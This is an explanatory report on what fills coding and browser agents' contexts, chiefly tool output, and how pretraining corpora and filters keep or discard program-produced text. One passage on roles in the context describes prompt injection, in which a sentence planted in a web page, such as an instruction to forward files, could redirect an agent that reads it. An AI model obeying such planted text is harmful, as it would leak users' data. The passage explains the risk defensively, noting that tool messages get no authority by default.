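# Tool outputs, logs and structured data in the contexts of language-model agents

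## How an agent's context is built, and what it means for training data to cover it

A language model is a program that reads a sequence of tokens and computes the probability of each possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation from a fixed vocabulary. To generate text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The text the model reads before producing its next output is its context, and the model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once.

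An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which are ordinary programs such as a terminal or a web browser. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools and passes their output back to the model. Agents now write code, debug systems and do research, and much of what they read comes from programs. Developers train the models mostly on web text, code and other documents, which raises the question of how well this training prepares them for what they read as agents.

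### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the user's message. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message without a tool call.

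Each new prompt therefore contains the whole of the previous one. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, write the growth as

$$H_{i+1} = H_i \,\|\, \Phi(\theta_i, m_i, u_i) \,\|\, o_i$$

Here $H_i$ is the context before step $i$; $\theta_i$, $m_i$ and $u_i$ are the model's reasoning, its message and its tool calls; $\Phi$ is the formatting that the model family requires; $o_i$ is the tool output; and the double bar joins texts end to end. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Compaction Theory* that one user message can set off dozens of such steps. When the context nears the window's limit, most harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a process developers call compaction. The full record of a run, from the instructions to the last answer, is called a trajectory.

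### A short trajectory

Take an invented session in which a small shop's code has one failing test. The context opens with a system prompt, the standing instructions from the harness's developers: `You are a coding agent in a user's repository. Read before you edit, and run the tests before you report back.` The tool definitions follow in JSON, a notation for structured data:

```json
{"type": "function", "name": "shell",
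 "description": "Run a command and return what it prints.",
 "parameters": {"type": "object",
  "properties": {"command": {"type": "string"}},
  "required": ["command"]}}
{"type": "function", "name": "edit_file",
 "description": "Replace one passage of a file.",
 "parameters": {"type": "object",
  "properties": {"path": {"type": "string"},
   "old": {"type": "string"}, "new": {"type": "string"}},
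  "required": ["path", "old", "new"]}}
```

Then comes the only line that the user types, `test_total fails, can you fix it?` The model responds with a tool call, `{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "ls -l; pytest -q"}}`, which lists the directory and runs the tests. The harness executes both commands and appends what they print:

```
total 12
-rw-r--r-- 1 dev dev 61 Nov 30 09:14 README.md
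-rw-r--r-- 1 dev dev 59 Nov 30 09:14 cart.py
-rw-r--r-- 1 dev dev 94 Nov 30 09:14 test_cart.py
F                                           [100%]
==================== FAILURES ====================
___________________ test_total ___________________

    def test_total():
>       assert total({"price": 4, "quantity": 3}) == 12

test_cart.py:4:
_ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _

order = {'price': 4, 'quantity': 3}

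    def total(order):
>       return order["price"] * order["qty"]
E       KeyError: 'qty'

cart.py:2: KeyError
============= short test summary info ============
FAILED test_cart.py::test_total - KeyError: 'qty'
1 failed in 0.03s
```

The function looks for a key named `qty`, while the order has one named `quantity`. The model's next call is `{"name": "edit_file", "arguments": {"path": "cart.py", "old": "qty", "new": "quantity"}}`, and the tool returns `{"status": "ok", "replacements": 1}`. A third call runs the tests again, and the terminal prints a row with a single dot and the line `1 passed in 0.01s`. The model ends with its answer to the user: `Fixed: total() looked up qty, but orders use quantity. The test now passes.`

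| Part | Source | Characters (approx.) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Harness developers | 110 | 6% |
| Tool definitions | Harness developers, in JSON | 480 | 28% |
| Request | User | 33 | 2% |
| Tool calls and final answer | Model | 280 | 16% |
| Tool output | Programs | 820 | 48% |

The user wrote about 2 per cent of this. Including the system prompt raises the share of ordinary prose written by people to about 8 per cent. Tool definitions are harder to classify, since developers may write them by hand or generate them from code; counting them all as human work gives 36 per cent. The machine output also includes four lines of source code that the test runner copied into its trace. In a real session, the proportions depend on the session's length. The system prompt for Codex is several hundred lines long, according to Tirmazi and colleagues. It makes up most of the context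 at the start, but it is added only once, while every further step adds more tool output.

### Who produced which part

The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. A chat template, a set of fixed markers, separates the messages and labels each with a role. In OpenAI's *harmony response format*, the template for its gpt-oss models, one marker opens a message and a header follows. A second marker opens the content, and a third usually closes it. The header gives the role (system, developer, user or assistant) or, for tool output, the tool's name. In OpenAI's example, a weather function returns a line of JSON with values for sunshine and temperature, under a header with the function's name. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly in any other format.

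Other model families use other templates, and the differences can change what the model receives. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, reports that Qwen 3 accepts a system message at any position and Qwen 3.5 only at the start. Gemma 3's template has roles only for the user and the model, so a tool message disappears from the prompt, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports. The notation in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) allows tool results under either a tool role or the user role, so a directory listing may reach one model as program output and another as user input.

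A model has to learn in training to treat text marked as tool output as data to use, not as instructions to follow, because the role marker alone doesn't enforce this distinction. Otherwise, anyone who can put a sentence such as "forward these files to this address" in a web page could get an agent that reads the page to follow it. This is why OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives tool messages no authority by default.

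### Where a model could have learned to read such text

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of documents and becomes a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses and reinforcement learning (RL) on rewards. Many developers now add a midtraining stage between the two. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define midtraining as any intermediate phase, typically on more specialised data mixed with general text, and usually smaller than pretraining but larger than post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) also treats it as a separate stage.

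During next-token training, developers can choose which tokens count. The training objective, or loss, has the form

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token $x_t$ after reading everything before it, and $m_t$ is 1 or 0. Setting $m_t$ to 0 is loss masking: the token stays in the context, but the model receives no training signal for predicting it. Pretraining typically masks nothing. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, an account of midtraining at NVIDIA, mask all tool responses in agent trajectories, and in their other data they mask items that a model should not imitate, such as hashes and timestamps.

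When tool outputs are masked from the loss, a model may be trained on millions of them and learn to act well on them without learning to predict them. Their presence in the training data therefore doesn't show that the model can predict them.

### Four ways for a context to be out of distribution

An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the data a model trained on. For agents, the phrase covers at least four situations, which can occur separately.

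The format may be rare in the training data. Programmers paste Python traces and directory listings into forum questions and bug reports, so those are likely to be familiar, while the field names of a company's private API may appear nowhere on the web. Token counts can partly measure this. Liu and colleagues compared corpora by how often each token occurs in them, and found that midtraining data closer to the target task by this measure tended to help more, with a correlation of 0.87 among their smallest models. But token counts ignore order, so shuffling the whole session above would not change its score.

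The order of an agent's context matters because familiar formats can appear in an unfamiliar sequence. JSON, English requests, file listings and error traces are all common, but a single document that cycles through them fifty times is less so. According to Singhal and colleagues, pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions.

Agent contexts are also much longer than typical pretraining sequences, which the same researchers say are 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long. Yuan and colleagues ran two open-weight models in the Claude Code harness on 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark. The accumulated contexts averaged between 69,000 and 80,000 tokens, eight to ten times the upper figure for pretraining, and the longest exceeded 145,000. Long inputs are rare in training but not absent, because developers extend the context window in a short later stage,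 to a million tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Length is a separate problem from arrangement, since a complete repository can be as long as any agent run without containing a tool call, and the invented session is oddly arranged at well under a thousand tokens.

An agent's situation can be unusual in training data even when the text looks ordinary. On a web page, people are usually discussing a failing test, and the next sentence has no effect on it. In an agent's context, the next tokens may be a command that the harness will execute. The command may delete a file, and the next tool output will depend on what happened. Similarly, an inbox full of plain English emails is ordinary text, but an agent reading it may have a tool that sends real replies. Rewriting tool output as fluent prose would deal with a rare format but not with an unusual situation.

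### Why improbable text may still be familiar

One way to look for unfamiliar input is to measure how well the model predicts it. Researchers often report bits per byte, which is the sum of $-\log_2 p$ over a text's tokens divided by the text's length in bytes, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token. Lower values mean the model predicts the text better.

Some text is unpredictable to any reader. Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, commonly labels each change with a 40-character hash. Programmers expect to find a hash there, but each of its characters is effectively a random choice among 16. Even a perfect predictor needs 4 bits for each character the first time a hash appears, and training on more hashes would not lower that. Each character is one byte, so this is about 17 times the 0.238 bits per byte that Singhal and colleagues measured for a base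 model on code repositories it had not trained on.

Information theory separates the two effects. If texts come from a source $P$ and the model assigns probabilities $Q$, then

$$\text{expected bits} = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The first term, the entropy, is the randomness of the source. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the model's wrong expectations, and only this part corresponds to unfamiliarity. For a hash, nearly all the loss comes from the first term. Nobody knows the entropy of terminal output in general, so a raw score on a log file is hard to interpret. A low score can also mislead. The same base model scored 0.171 on selected turns of agent trajectories, better than on code, but this is weak evidence that agent work was more familiar to it, since a trajectory keeps repeating file names and lines that are already in view.

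Comparing models with different training on the same text is more informative, because the text's entropy cancels out in the comparison and any fall in bits reflects better prediction. Prediction is still only a proxy for behaviour. Singhal and colleagues found that bits per byte did not track results after post-training closely enough to guide their choices.

### What is in dispute

Some arguments that pretrained models will behave predictably rely on the claim that a model trained on most of what people write will seldom receive a strange input. That claim assumes the model's inputs resemble human-written text, and only a small part of the session above obviously does.

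*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of midtraining for coding agents, argues that there is a gap between ordinary training data and what an agent does. Ordinary training data consists of finished things such as complete files and merged changes. The GitHub record of a change includes which files a developer altered, but it leaves out the steps an agent has to work through: finding those files, reading others for context, and using failed tests to revise the next attempt.

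Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, see much more continuity between ordinary code and an agent's context. When a program calls a function, code elsewhere computes a value, and the following lines use that value. An agent's tool call, the output and the next step follow the same pattern. Ordinary code therefore contains a vast number of examples, although they think left-to-right pretraining makes poor use of them. They removed functions from Python files and trained models to fill the gaps, using no tool-use data. After identical agent training, a 14-billion-parameter model with this extra stage scored 3.9 points higher than one without it on τ-bench, which tests tool use outside programming. They call the likeness structural rather than literal. Another model also wrote the reasoning that accompanied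 each training example, so the function calls may not account for all of the improvement.

Neither result establishes how unfamiliar an agent's context is to a model that has had only pretraining. Both come from models tested after further training, which can improve an agent by teaching it what to do next, whether or not it had trouble understanding its context.

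## What fills the context in real coding sessions

In the invented session, the user typed about 2 per cent of the text and programs returned nearly half of it. Real sessions can run for hours and cover many requests, so their proportions may differ. Several groups published measurements in 2026, but most recorded how much text entered the context but not the text itself, so working out where it came from takes some arithmetic.

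### A week of GitHub Copilot

*Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analyses traces of the coding agent in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, from the first week of June 2026. The sample covers 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users. Each session is divided into turns, which run from a user's message to the agent's final response and can include any number of tool calls. The user starts one model call per turn, and the agent starts the rest, which make up 87 per cent of all model calls.

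The median call sent the model 68,000 tokens and got 247 back. Earlier studies had found a median prompt of about 750 tokens for ordinary text requests. Much of the difference comes from the harness resending earlier context. On average, conversation history made up 48 per cent of a prompt, function-call messages 28 per cent and the system prompt 14 per cent. Repository instructions and other material made up the remaining 10 per cent.

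The telemetry recorded token counts, timings, tool names and whether each call succeeded. It held no prompts, file contents, tool arguments or model outputs, so the researchers couldn't check what each label covered. It also left out reasoning tokens and came only from the United States. The summary gives a total of 95 trillion tokens, but the description of the data gives about 45 trillion prompt tokens. Because these totals disagree, the proportions are safer to use than the volumes.

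The largest category, history (48 per cent), has no definition. Liu, Qiu and colleagues attribute it to the model and treat the 28 per cent as tool results. That is hard to accept given the sizes. In a 68,000-token prompt, 48 per cent is about 33,000 tokens. A model call produced about 600 tokens on average (4,000 per turn, spread over 6.6 calls), so the model would need more than 50 calls to write that much, and the median session had 15. This isn't proof, since long sessions supply many of the calls, and user messages or uncounted reasoning could fill some of the space. But history probably includes tool outputs from earlier in the session, in which case 28 per cent understates their share. The upper limit is 76 per cent, if history consists entirely of tool outputs.

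Compaction replaces tool output with a model's summary, which makes the categories even harder to separate. It occurred in 7.8 per cent of sessions, but those sessions used 44 per cent of all tokens. The median compaction removed 73 per cent of the prompt.

### When a tool keeps failing

Liu, Qiu and colleagues also grouped turns by tools, length and token use. One group, 9 per cent of turns, consists of long sequences of failures and retries. Its median turn has 36 model calls and 34 rounds of tool use, and each call processes more than 80,000 tokens, including the error output so far. In one such turn, the agent read a file, ran a build, fetched the errors and tried a terminal command, which failed. It then fetched the errors again, edited a file and rebuilt, and continued like this for 36 calls.

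Error messages accumulate in these contexts, but they probably don't make up most of the text. A successful build added only about 60 tokens, and a failed one typically added seven to eight times as many. At that rate, 34 failed builds would add roughly 15,000 tokens, less than a fifth of an 80,000-token context. With most other tools, a failure added about as much text as a success or somewhat less, and failed test runs returned less than passing ones.

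Long failure loops also occur in benchmark runs. Yuan and colleagues tested the open-weight model Gemma 4 on ADE-Bench, a set of data-analytics tasks. With its reasoning mode off, the model made 2,757 attempts to edit files, and 95.4 per cent of them failed. One run lasted 786 turns, where a turn is one round of tool calls. Runs averaged 109 turns with reasoning off and 18 with it on. The model recovered far better when it could reason before acting, and because the model, harness and tasks were the same in both conditions, an unfamiliar error format can't be the whole explanation for the failures.

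Some failures come from a mismatch between the harness and what the model has learned. *Trajectory shapes*, an analysis by the software company nilenso, examined runs from October 2025 of OpenAI's GPT-5 in SWE-agent, an open-source harness for coding tasks. Tool calls failed in about 20 per cent of the steps. The most notable failures were repeated calls to `apply_patch`, Codex's main editing tool, which SWE-agent didn't offer. The model was probably repeating a pattern learned for another harness, which is a different problem from misreading a tool's output.

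### What makes a context grow

For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. The sessions come from the University of Washington group's own daily work, so they may not represent other kinds of programming. A step is one model call and the tool calls it produces. The median step read about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and 875 new tokens, and produced 214 tokens.

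They sort steps by what set them off. A user-initiated step follows a message from the user, and a tool-initiated step follows a tool's output. For each kind they report the number of steps, the share of steps at which the context grew and the average growth at those steps. Multiplying the three gives the total growth:

$$G = N \times p \times \bar{g}$$

In Claude Code, tool-initiated steps add 120,702 × 0.9979 × 1,746, or about 210 million tokens, and user-initiated steps add 16,927 × 0.9821 × 1,527, or about 25 million. Tool-initiated steps therefore account for 89 per cent of the growth. The same calculation for Codex gives 341 million tokens for tool-initiated steps and 32 million for user-initiated steps, so tool-initiated steps account for 91 per cent.

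These percentages largely reflect how often the agent continues without the user, since tool-initiated steps were 88 per cent of the steps in Claude Code and 92 per cent in Codex. They also overstate the contribution of tools, because the growth includes the model's own output. Zhu and colleagues report the growth that remains after subtracting the model's output, which makes it possible to split the total three ways:

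| Source of growth | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| New text at tool-initiated steps | 131 million tokens (55%) | 268 million (72%) |
| The model's own output | 94 million (40%) | 85 million (23%) |
| New text at user-initiated steps | 11 million (5%) | 20 million (5%) |

The model's own writing is therefore a large part of what it later reads, especially in Claude Code. The 5 per cent figure for users is approximate because a message that a user sends while the agent is working arrives with the next tool output and counts as part of a tool-initiated step.

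Software writes some of the messages that appear to come from the user. *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds benchmarks from recorded agent sessions, separates these from the messages people wrote. People wrote 75 per cent of the inputs outside tool results in its Claude Code sessions, but only 31 per cent in its sessions from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The harness generated the rest, including reminders, instructions for particular skills and scheduled "heartbeat" messages that prompt the agent to act.

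The calculation also omits the first step of each session. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the fixed text that recent versions of Claude Code and Codex send at that step. Claude Code sends about 4,100 tokens of system prompt and 8,700 of tool definitions, and Codex sends about 6,100 and 5,300. If the TraceLab sessions started with similar amounts, this text would add about 34 million tokens for Claude Code and 18 million for Codex. New text at tool-initiated steps would then make up roughly 48 per cent of everything that entered the contexts for Claude Code and 68 per cent for Codex.

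### Which tools the text comes from

Whether training data covers this text depends partly on which programs produce it. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, gathered almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had agreed to share their logs. The sessions contain about 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine for each user prompt. More than 45 per cent of the calls are shell commands:

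| Tool calls in SWE-chat | Share |
|---|---|
| Shell: listing, printing and moving files | 12.3% |
| Shell: git and GitHub commands | 10.5% |
| Shell: builds, package managers and running programs | 5.9% |
| Shell: network commands | 1.6% |
| Shell: other commands | 15.7% |
| Reading a file with a dedicated tool | 14.7% |
| Editing a file | 14.0% |
| Searching text with grep | 7.7% |
| Tools that users connected through MCP | 1.4% |
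| Fetching or searching the web | 0.3% |

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting outside tools to a model. Tools connected this way are the most likely source of private formats, but they account for few of these calls. Most calls go to programs whose output is common in public documentation and bug reports, so rare formats are probably a smaller concern for coding agents than the length and arrangement of the context. But these counts don't measure the length of replies, and a single reply from an unusual tool can be long. The sample also leans towards early adopters, with about 16 per cent of its sessions coming from the repository of Entire.io, which makes the logging software.

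The pattern is similar in other harnesses, but the proportions differ. Copilot's file-reading tool received 35 per cent of all calls and its terminal 17 per cent. In TraceLab, command tools received 47 per cent of calls in Claude Code and 65 per cent in Codex. The split between reading files and running commands depends partly on which tools the harness offers, because an agent can also read a file by printing it in the terminal.

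File reads were the largest source of tool-output tokens in the benchmark runs that Park and colleagues analysed. A good part of tool output is therefore source code and documentation, which tools retrieve rather than generate. Pretraining covers such text well, but not arranged as it is in an agent's context. Agents also often read far more than they need. Park and colleagues counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value from it, and by that measure agents used only 29 per cent of the file text they read.

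In the SWE-chat sessions, agents wrote 55 per cent of the committed lines on average. When a later agent opens a file containing those lines, it receives another model's work as tool output.

### Why the published shares differ

Research on trimming old tool output found that observations, another name for tool outputs, make up about 84 per cent of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn, a higher figure than any above. A turn here is a single step, made up of the model's reasoning, its tool call and the result. It excludes the system prompt and the user's request.

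The Copilot percentages describe whole prompts, averaged over calls. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), a comparison of tool designs for coding agents, defines two ways of counting tool output. Observation tokens include each output once, when it arrives, while input tokens include it again at every later call. Repeated counting gives more weight to early text. For example, if a session opens with 12,000 tokens of instructions and each of 50 steps adds 1,000 more, the instructions are 19 per cent of the text when counted once, but 33 per cent of the total input across all 50 prompts.

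Leaving out the text at user-initiated steps makes the TraceLab figures nearly comparable with the SWE-agent one. New text at tool-initiated steps is then 58 per cent of the remainder for Claude Code and 76 per cent for Codex. Hidden reasoning accounts for much of the remaining gap between Codex and SWE-agent. Codex's logs include 37 million reasoning tokens, and excluding them raises its share to about 85 per cent. Claude Code's logs don't list reasoning tokens separately, so the same correction isn't possible. The close match between Codex and SWE-agent may be partly luck, since the tasks and tools differ.

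Harnesses also control how much tool output reaches the model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a test suite that could add 30,000 tokens in one call. The paper's harness usually replaced such a result with a summary of under 100 tokens, and moved any output above 8,000 characters to a file. The same session could therefore be mostly tool output in one harness and mostly model text in another.

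The studies also differ in what they count. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of working memory in coding agents, counts code and other "artifacts" separately from tool output, although agents get much of their code as tool output, by reading files. *SkillGym* (2026), which trains models on recorded problem-solving, measures the saved text of successful runs, including any reasoning kept in the logs.

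| Measurement | What the share is a part of | Share of tool output |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | One step: reasoning, tool call and result | about 84% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Codex | Growth, without text at user-initiated steps | 76% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Code | Growth, without text at user-initiated steps | 58% |
| Liu, Qiu and colleagues | Average prompt | 28%, or more if history includes tool output |
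| *Measure Before You Manage* | Context at step 10, in 25 runs | 35%, or up to 72% with artifacts |
| *SkillGym* | Saved text, all runs | 34% |
| *SkillGym* | Saved text, GPT-5.4 runs | 56% |

A reasonable estimate is that tool output makes up about half to three-quarters of the context in long Claude Code and Codex sessions, where it is the largest source of new text, but no single percentage fits all coding agents. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that tool outputs were the largest part of the context in real user sessions. Instructions can take up a larger share in short runs. In *Measure Before You Manage*, they still made up 28 per cent of the context at step five. Benchmarks can therefore mislead when their runs are short. Park and colleagues' runs averaged between 19,000 and 62,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark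 and model, compared with 99,000 in TraceLab.

### Browser and customer-service agents

There appear to be no comparable measurements for agents that browse the web or serve customers. The published work describes these agents' inputs or reports total tokens, but does not break the context down by source.

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), a text-based browser agent receives the user's instruction, its last action with any error, the page's address and a flattened accessibility tree at each step. The tree is a structured list of page elements, here limited to the visible ones that the agent can click, each with a short identifier such as `a51`. The input is limited to 26,000 tokens, and when a session exceeds that, the harness replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts. Page data probably takes up most of the context,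 in a format that is much less common in ordinary documents than source code is. The limit also keeps the context from growing as long as it does in coding agents.

Customer-service agents could differ more, because the customer keeps sending messages throughout the conversation. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested such agents on τ-bench, where another language model plays the customer. It reports the total tokens the agent used in each conversation, which doesn't show how many came from the customer and how many from the company's database. The Copilot and TraceLab proportions therefore can't be assumed to apply to these agents.

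## What public pretraining corpora keep and discard

How familiar a model is with the text that coding agents read depends on what its developers left in the training data, and many standard cleaning steps remove text that programs produced. Only public corpora show this in detail, because leading laboratories don't publish their training mixtures. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that even companies that release a model's weights often keep its training data private. Public corpora therefore show what common methods do to machine-produced text, but not what the strongest commercial models were trained on.

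### From web page to training text

Most web corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), software usually then extracts the main text from each page's HTML, identifies the language, applies quality rules and finally removes near-duplicates.

Take an invented blog post about the failing test in the shop's code:

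```html
<head><title>A wrong key</title>
<script type="application/ld+json">
{"@type": "BlogPosting", "datePublished": "2026-11-30"}
</script></head>
<body><nav><a href="/">Home</a> <a href="/posts">Posts</a></nav>
<p>The test failed because the function looked up the wrong key.</p>
<pre>cart.py:2: KeyError
1 failed in 0.03s</pre></body>
```

Extraction, the first step, removes most of this before any quality filter runs. It strips out the tags, the menu and the JSON in the script element, which a browser doesn't display. The archive never contained the accessibility trees that some browser agents read, because a browser builds the tree when it opens a page and the crawler saves only the page's source.

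Text extraction keeps the sentence in the post but may lose the two lines of test output. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three widely used extraction programs. jusText filters the blocks of a page by their length, links and number of common words, and it often drops code blocks and tables. trafilatura keeps some code blocks but can run their lines together and strip the indentation. resiliparse preserves spacing better. Among open corpora, Nemotron-CC uses jusText, FineWeb uses trafilatura and DCLM uses resiliparse.

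To see whether this matters, Li and colleagues collected web pages with code blocks, ran each extractor on them and used the results in the last stage of training a 7-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the model scored 25.0 per cent with resiliparse, 24.0 with trafilatura and 21.4 with jusText. It scored 22.5 when ordinary web pages replaced the code pages, so using code pages extracted with jusText was worse than using none. The researchers couldn't check how much scores vary between runs at this model size, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

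The differences were larger for tables. Models trained partly on pages with tables correctly answered 11.9 per cent of questions about Wikipedia tables when resiliparse had extracted the pages' text, 3.7 per cent with trafilatura and 1.6 per cent with jusText. Resiliparse lays out tables with spaces, yet the benefit carried over to most of the other layouts tested, with JSON as the exception. This suggests that training on one table format can help a model read others.

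NVIDIA has since changed how it extracts text from technical pages. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) introduced a method that converts pages with Lynx, a text-only browser, and keeps the layout of formulas and code. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) applies the method to pages with code. After Lynx renders a page, a language model removes menus and similar material but keeps code snippets, configuration blocks and API references. The resulting corpus, Nemotron-CC-Code-v1, has 428 billion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes another developer's model, whose first training phase included three passes over this corpus, its largest source of code.

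### The curly-bracket rule and its successors

Corpus developers apply quality rules after extracting the text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced the T5 model and C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which had an influential early set of these rules. C4's developers wanted natural English and treated error messages, menus and duplicate text as boilerplate. They kept only lines that ended in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark, and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also removed every page containing the character `{`, because it is common in programming languages and rare in prose.

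A JSON object always starts with a curly bracket, so no page that displayed one could enter C4. The same rule would exclude a page that quoted the failed test from the invented session, because the trace contains `order = {'price': 4, 'quantity': 3}`. Even without that line, the rule about line endings would remove nearly all the output. No line of the directory listing ends in a permitted mark, and in the test output only the two lines that end in `'qty'` could pass, if a single quotation mark is permitted.

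*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) found the ban on curly brackets in a later corpus as well. *FineWeb-zhtw* (2024), which describes a corpus of Traditional Chinese, softens the ban. It removes individual lines with curly brackets and drops a whole document only when more than 1 per cent of its characters are brackets. Explanatory text with an occasional code snippet can pass this test, but JSON such as the tool reply `{"status": "ok", "replacements": 1}` can't, because 2 of its 35 characters, or almost 6 per cent, are brackets.

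Rules of this kind depend on a text's form, not its content. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on text from crawler tarpits, which are programs that trap AI companies' crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4 per cent of this text survived curation, but 91.9 per cent survived when the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. A useful log may fail the same rules just because log lines seldom end with full stops.

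### What a recent open corpus removes

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, documents each step in making their pretraining corpus, Dolma 3. The web part starts as text that resiliparse extracted from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the latest from December 2024.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Extracted text | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on web address, length, symbols, repetition, spam and language | 38.8 billion |
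| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Fewer than 4 per cent of the documents remain. The rules now remove documents with too many symbols, too few letters or too much internal repetition, rather than singling out one character. All three traits are typical of directory listings and logs. But the rules apply to whole documents, so a few lines of terminal output can survive inside a long explanation, while a page that is mostly output probably won't. The output that remains in web text is therefore likely to be in short pieces surrounded by a person's commentary. In an agent's context, output can run for thousands of tokens with no commentary except the model's own.

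The last step of deduplication deletes repeats of passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy. This removed 14 per cent of the remaining text. The loss is harmless for most purposes because the passages are largely page headers, footers and other boilerplate. However, an agent that reruns a failing build may read almost the same message many times, and deduplication makes such repetition rarer in training.

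The Olmo researchers then scored the surviving pages with a quality classifier and repeated the best-scoring ones up to seven times. They had trained the classifier to favour text that resembles simple explanations and conversations with assistants, so bare program output probably scores poorly, although they don't report scores for it.

Web pages make up 76.1 per cent of Dolma 3's final mixture of about 6 trillion tokens, and academic PDFs make up another 13.6 per cent. The pipeline discards PDFs that are more than 30 per cent tables or 20 per cent numbers, then converts the tables in the rest from Markdown to HTML. The mixture therefore contains HTML table tags in its scientific papers but not in its web pages, where extraction has removed them.

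### What code and forum data retain

Code from GitHub makes up 6.9 per cent of the Dolma 3 mixture. It comes from Stack-Edu, a selection of educational code from The Stack v2, which the developers repeated about three times to reach that share. *Olmix* (2026), which explains how they chose the proportions, gives token counts for 14 languages in Stack-Edu. Java has 31.3 billion tokens, Markdown 28.9 billion and Python 18.0 billion. Shell scripts have 2.5 billion, but they contain the commands that people type and seldom the output. The 14 counts add up to about 134 billion of the roughly 137 billion tokens in Stack-Edu, so all other file types, including any JSON and HTML, make up at most about 2 per cent.

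The Stack v2 itself is much broader, drawing on Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. HTML was its largest language, with 2,420 GB after deduplication, but only 99 GB of that reached the training set for the StarCoder2 models. Lozhkov and colleagues dropped HTML files in which visible text made up less than a fifth of the code, then reduced the rest because they expected Markdown to contain more documentation. They cut data files such as JSON, XML and YAML to 8 GB, in a training set of about 1,900 GB.

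Several of their other rules target text that programs write. They removed files that a classifier or a comment near the top identified as auto-generated, files with long stretches of encoded data, and JSON and plain-text files of more than 512 lines. They kept plain-text files only if they had names such as "readme", "notes" or "requirements", so they would usually have removed a saved terminal log. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, used the older StarCoder data with a further rule against repetition, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). This rule removed any file in which a single word made up more than 30 per cent of the text, so it would exclude a log in which every third word was "INFO".

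These rules made sense for models trained to write code, which gain little from predicting the same few tokens repeated through a long data file. But the rules remove some of the most relevant examples for a model that will later read tool output.

Program output survives better where people have copied it into their own writing, such as bug reports and questions on sites like Stack Overflow. On GitHub, a bug report and its replies form an issue thread. Lozhkov and colleagues cut the middle out of issue comments longer than 100 lines but always kept the last 20 lines. This suits Python traces, which end with the error. They also removed comments by bots, including any automated test reports.

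Notebooks come closest to the agent loop. In a notebook, a programmer writes a piece of code, runs it and sees the result directly below, often with notes between the pieces. The Stack v2 includes 4.6 million notebooks in a form that keeps text, code and output in their original order, separated by markers. A model trained on these has often read code, then its output, then the next piece of code. The resemblance is weaker where several code blocks followed one another without notes, because the pipeline merged them and kept only the last output. Programmers can also tidy a notebook before they share it, so failed attempts may be missing.

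Later datasets add further material, some of it for midtraining:

| Material | Dataset | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks with output | The Stack v2 | 14.7 billion |
| Issue threads | The Stack v2 | 11.1 billion |
| Pull requests (proposed code changes, with discussion) | The Stack v2 | 19.5 billion |
| Stack Overflow | The Stack v2 | 10.3 billion |
| Stack Exchange, 364 communities | daVinci-LLM | about 20 billion |
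| Web pages with code | Nemotron-CC-Code-v1 | 428 billion |
| Pull requests with repository files | NVIDIA midtraining data | 217 billion |
| Edits and commit histories | NVIDIA midtraining data | 16 billion |
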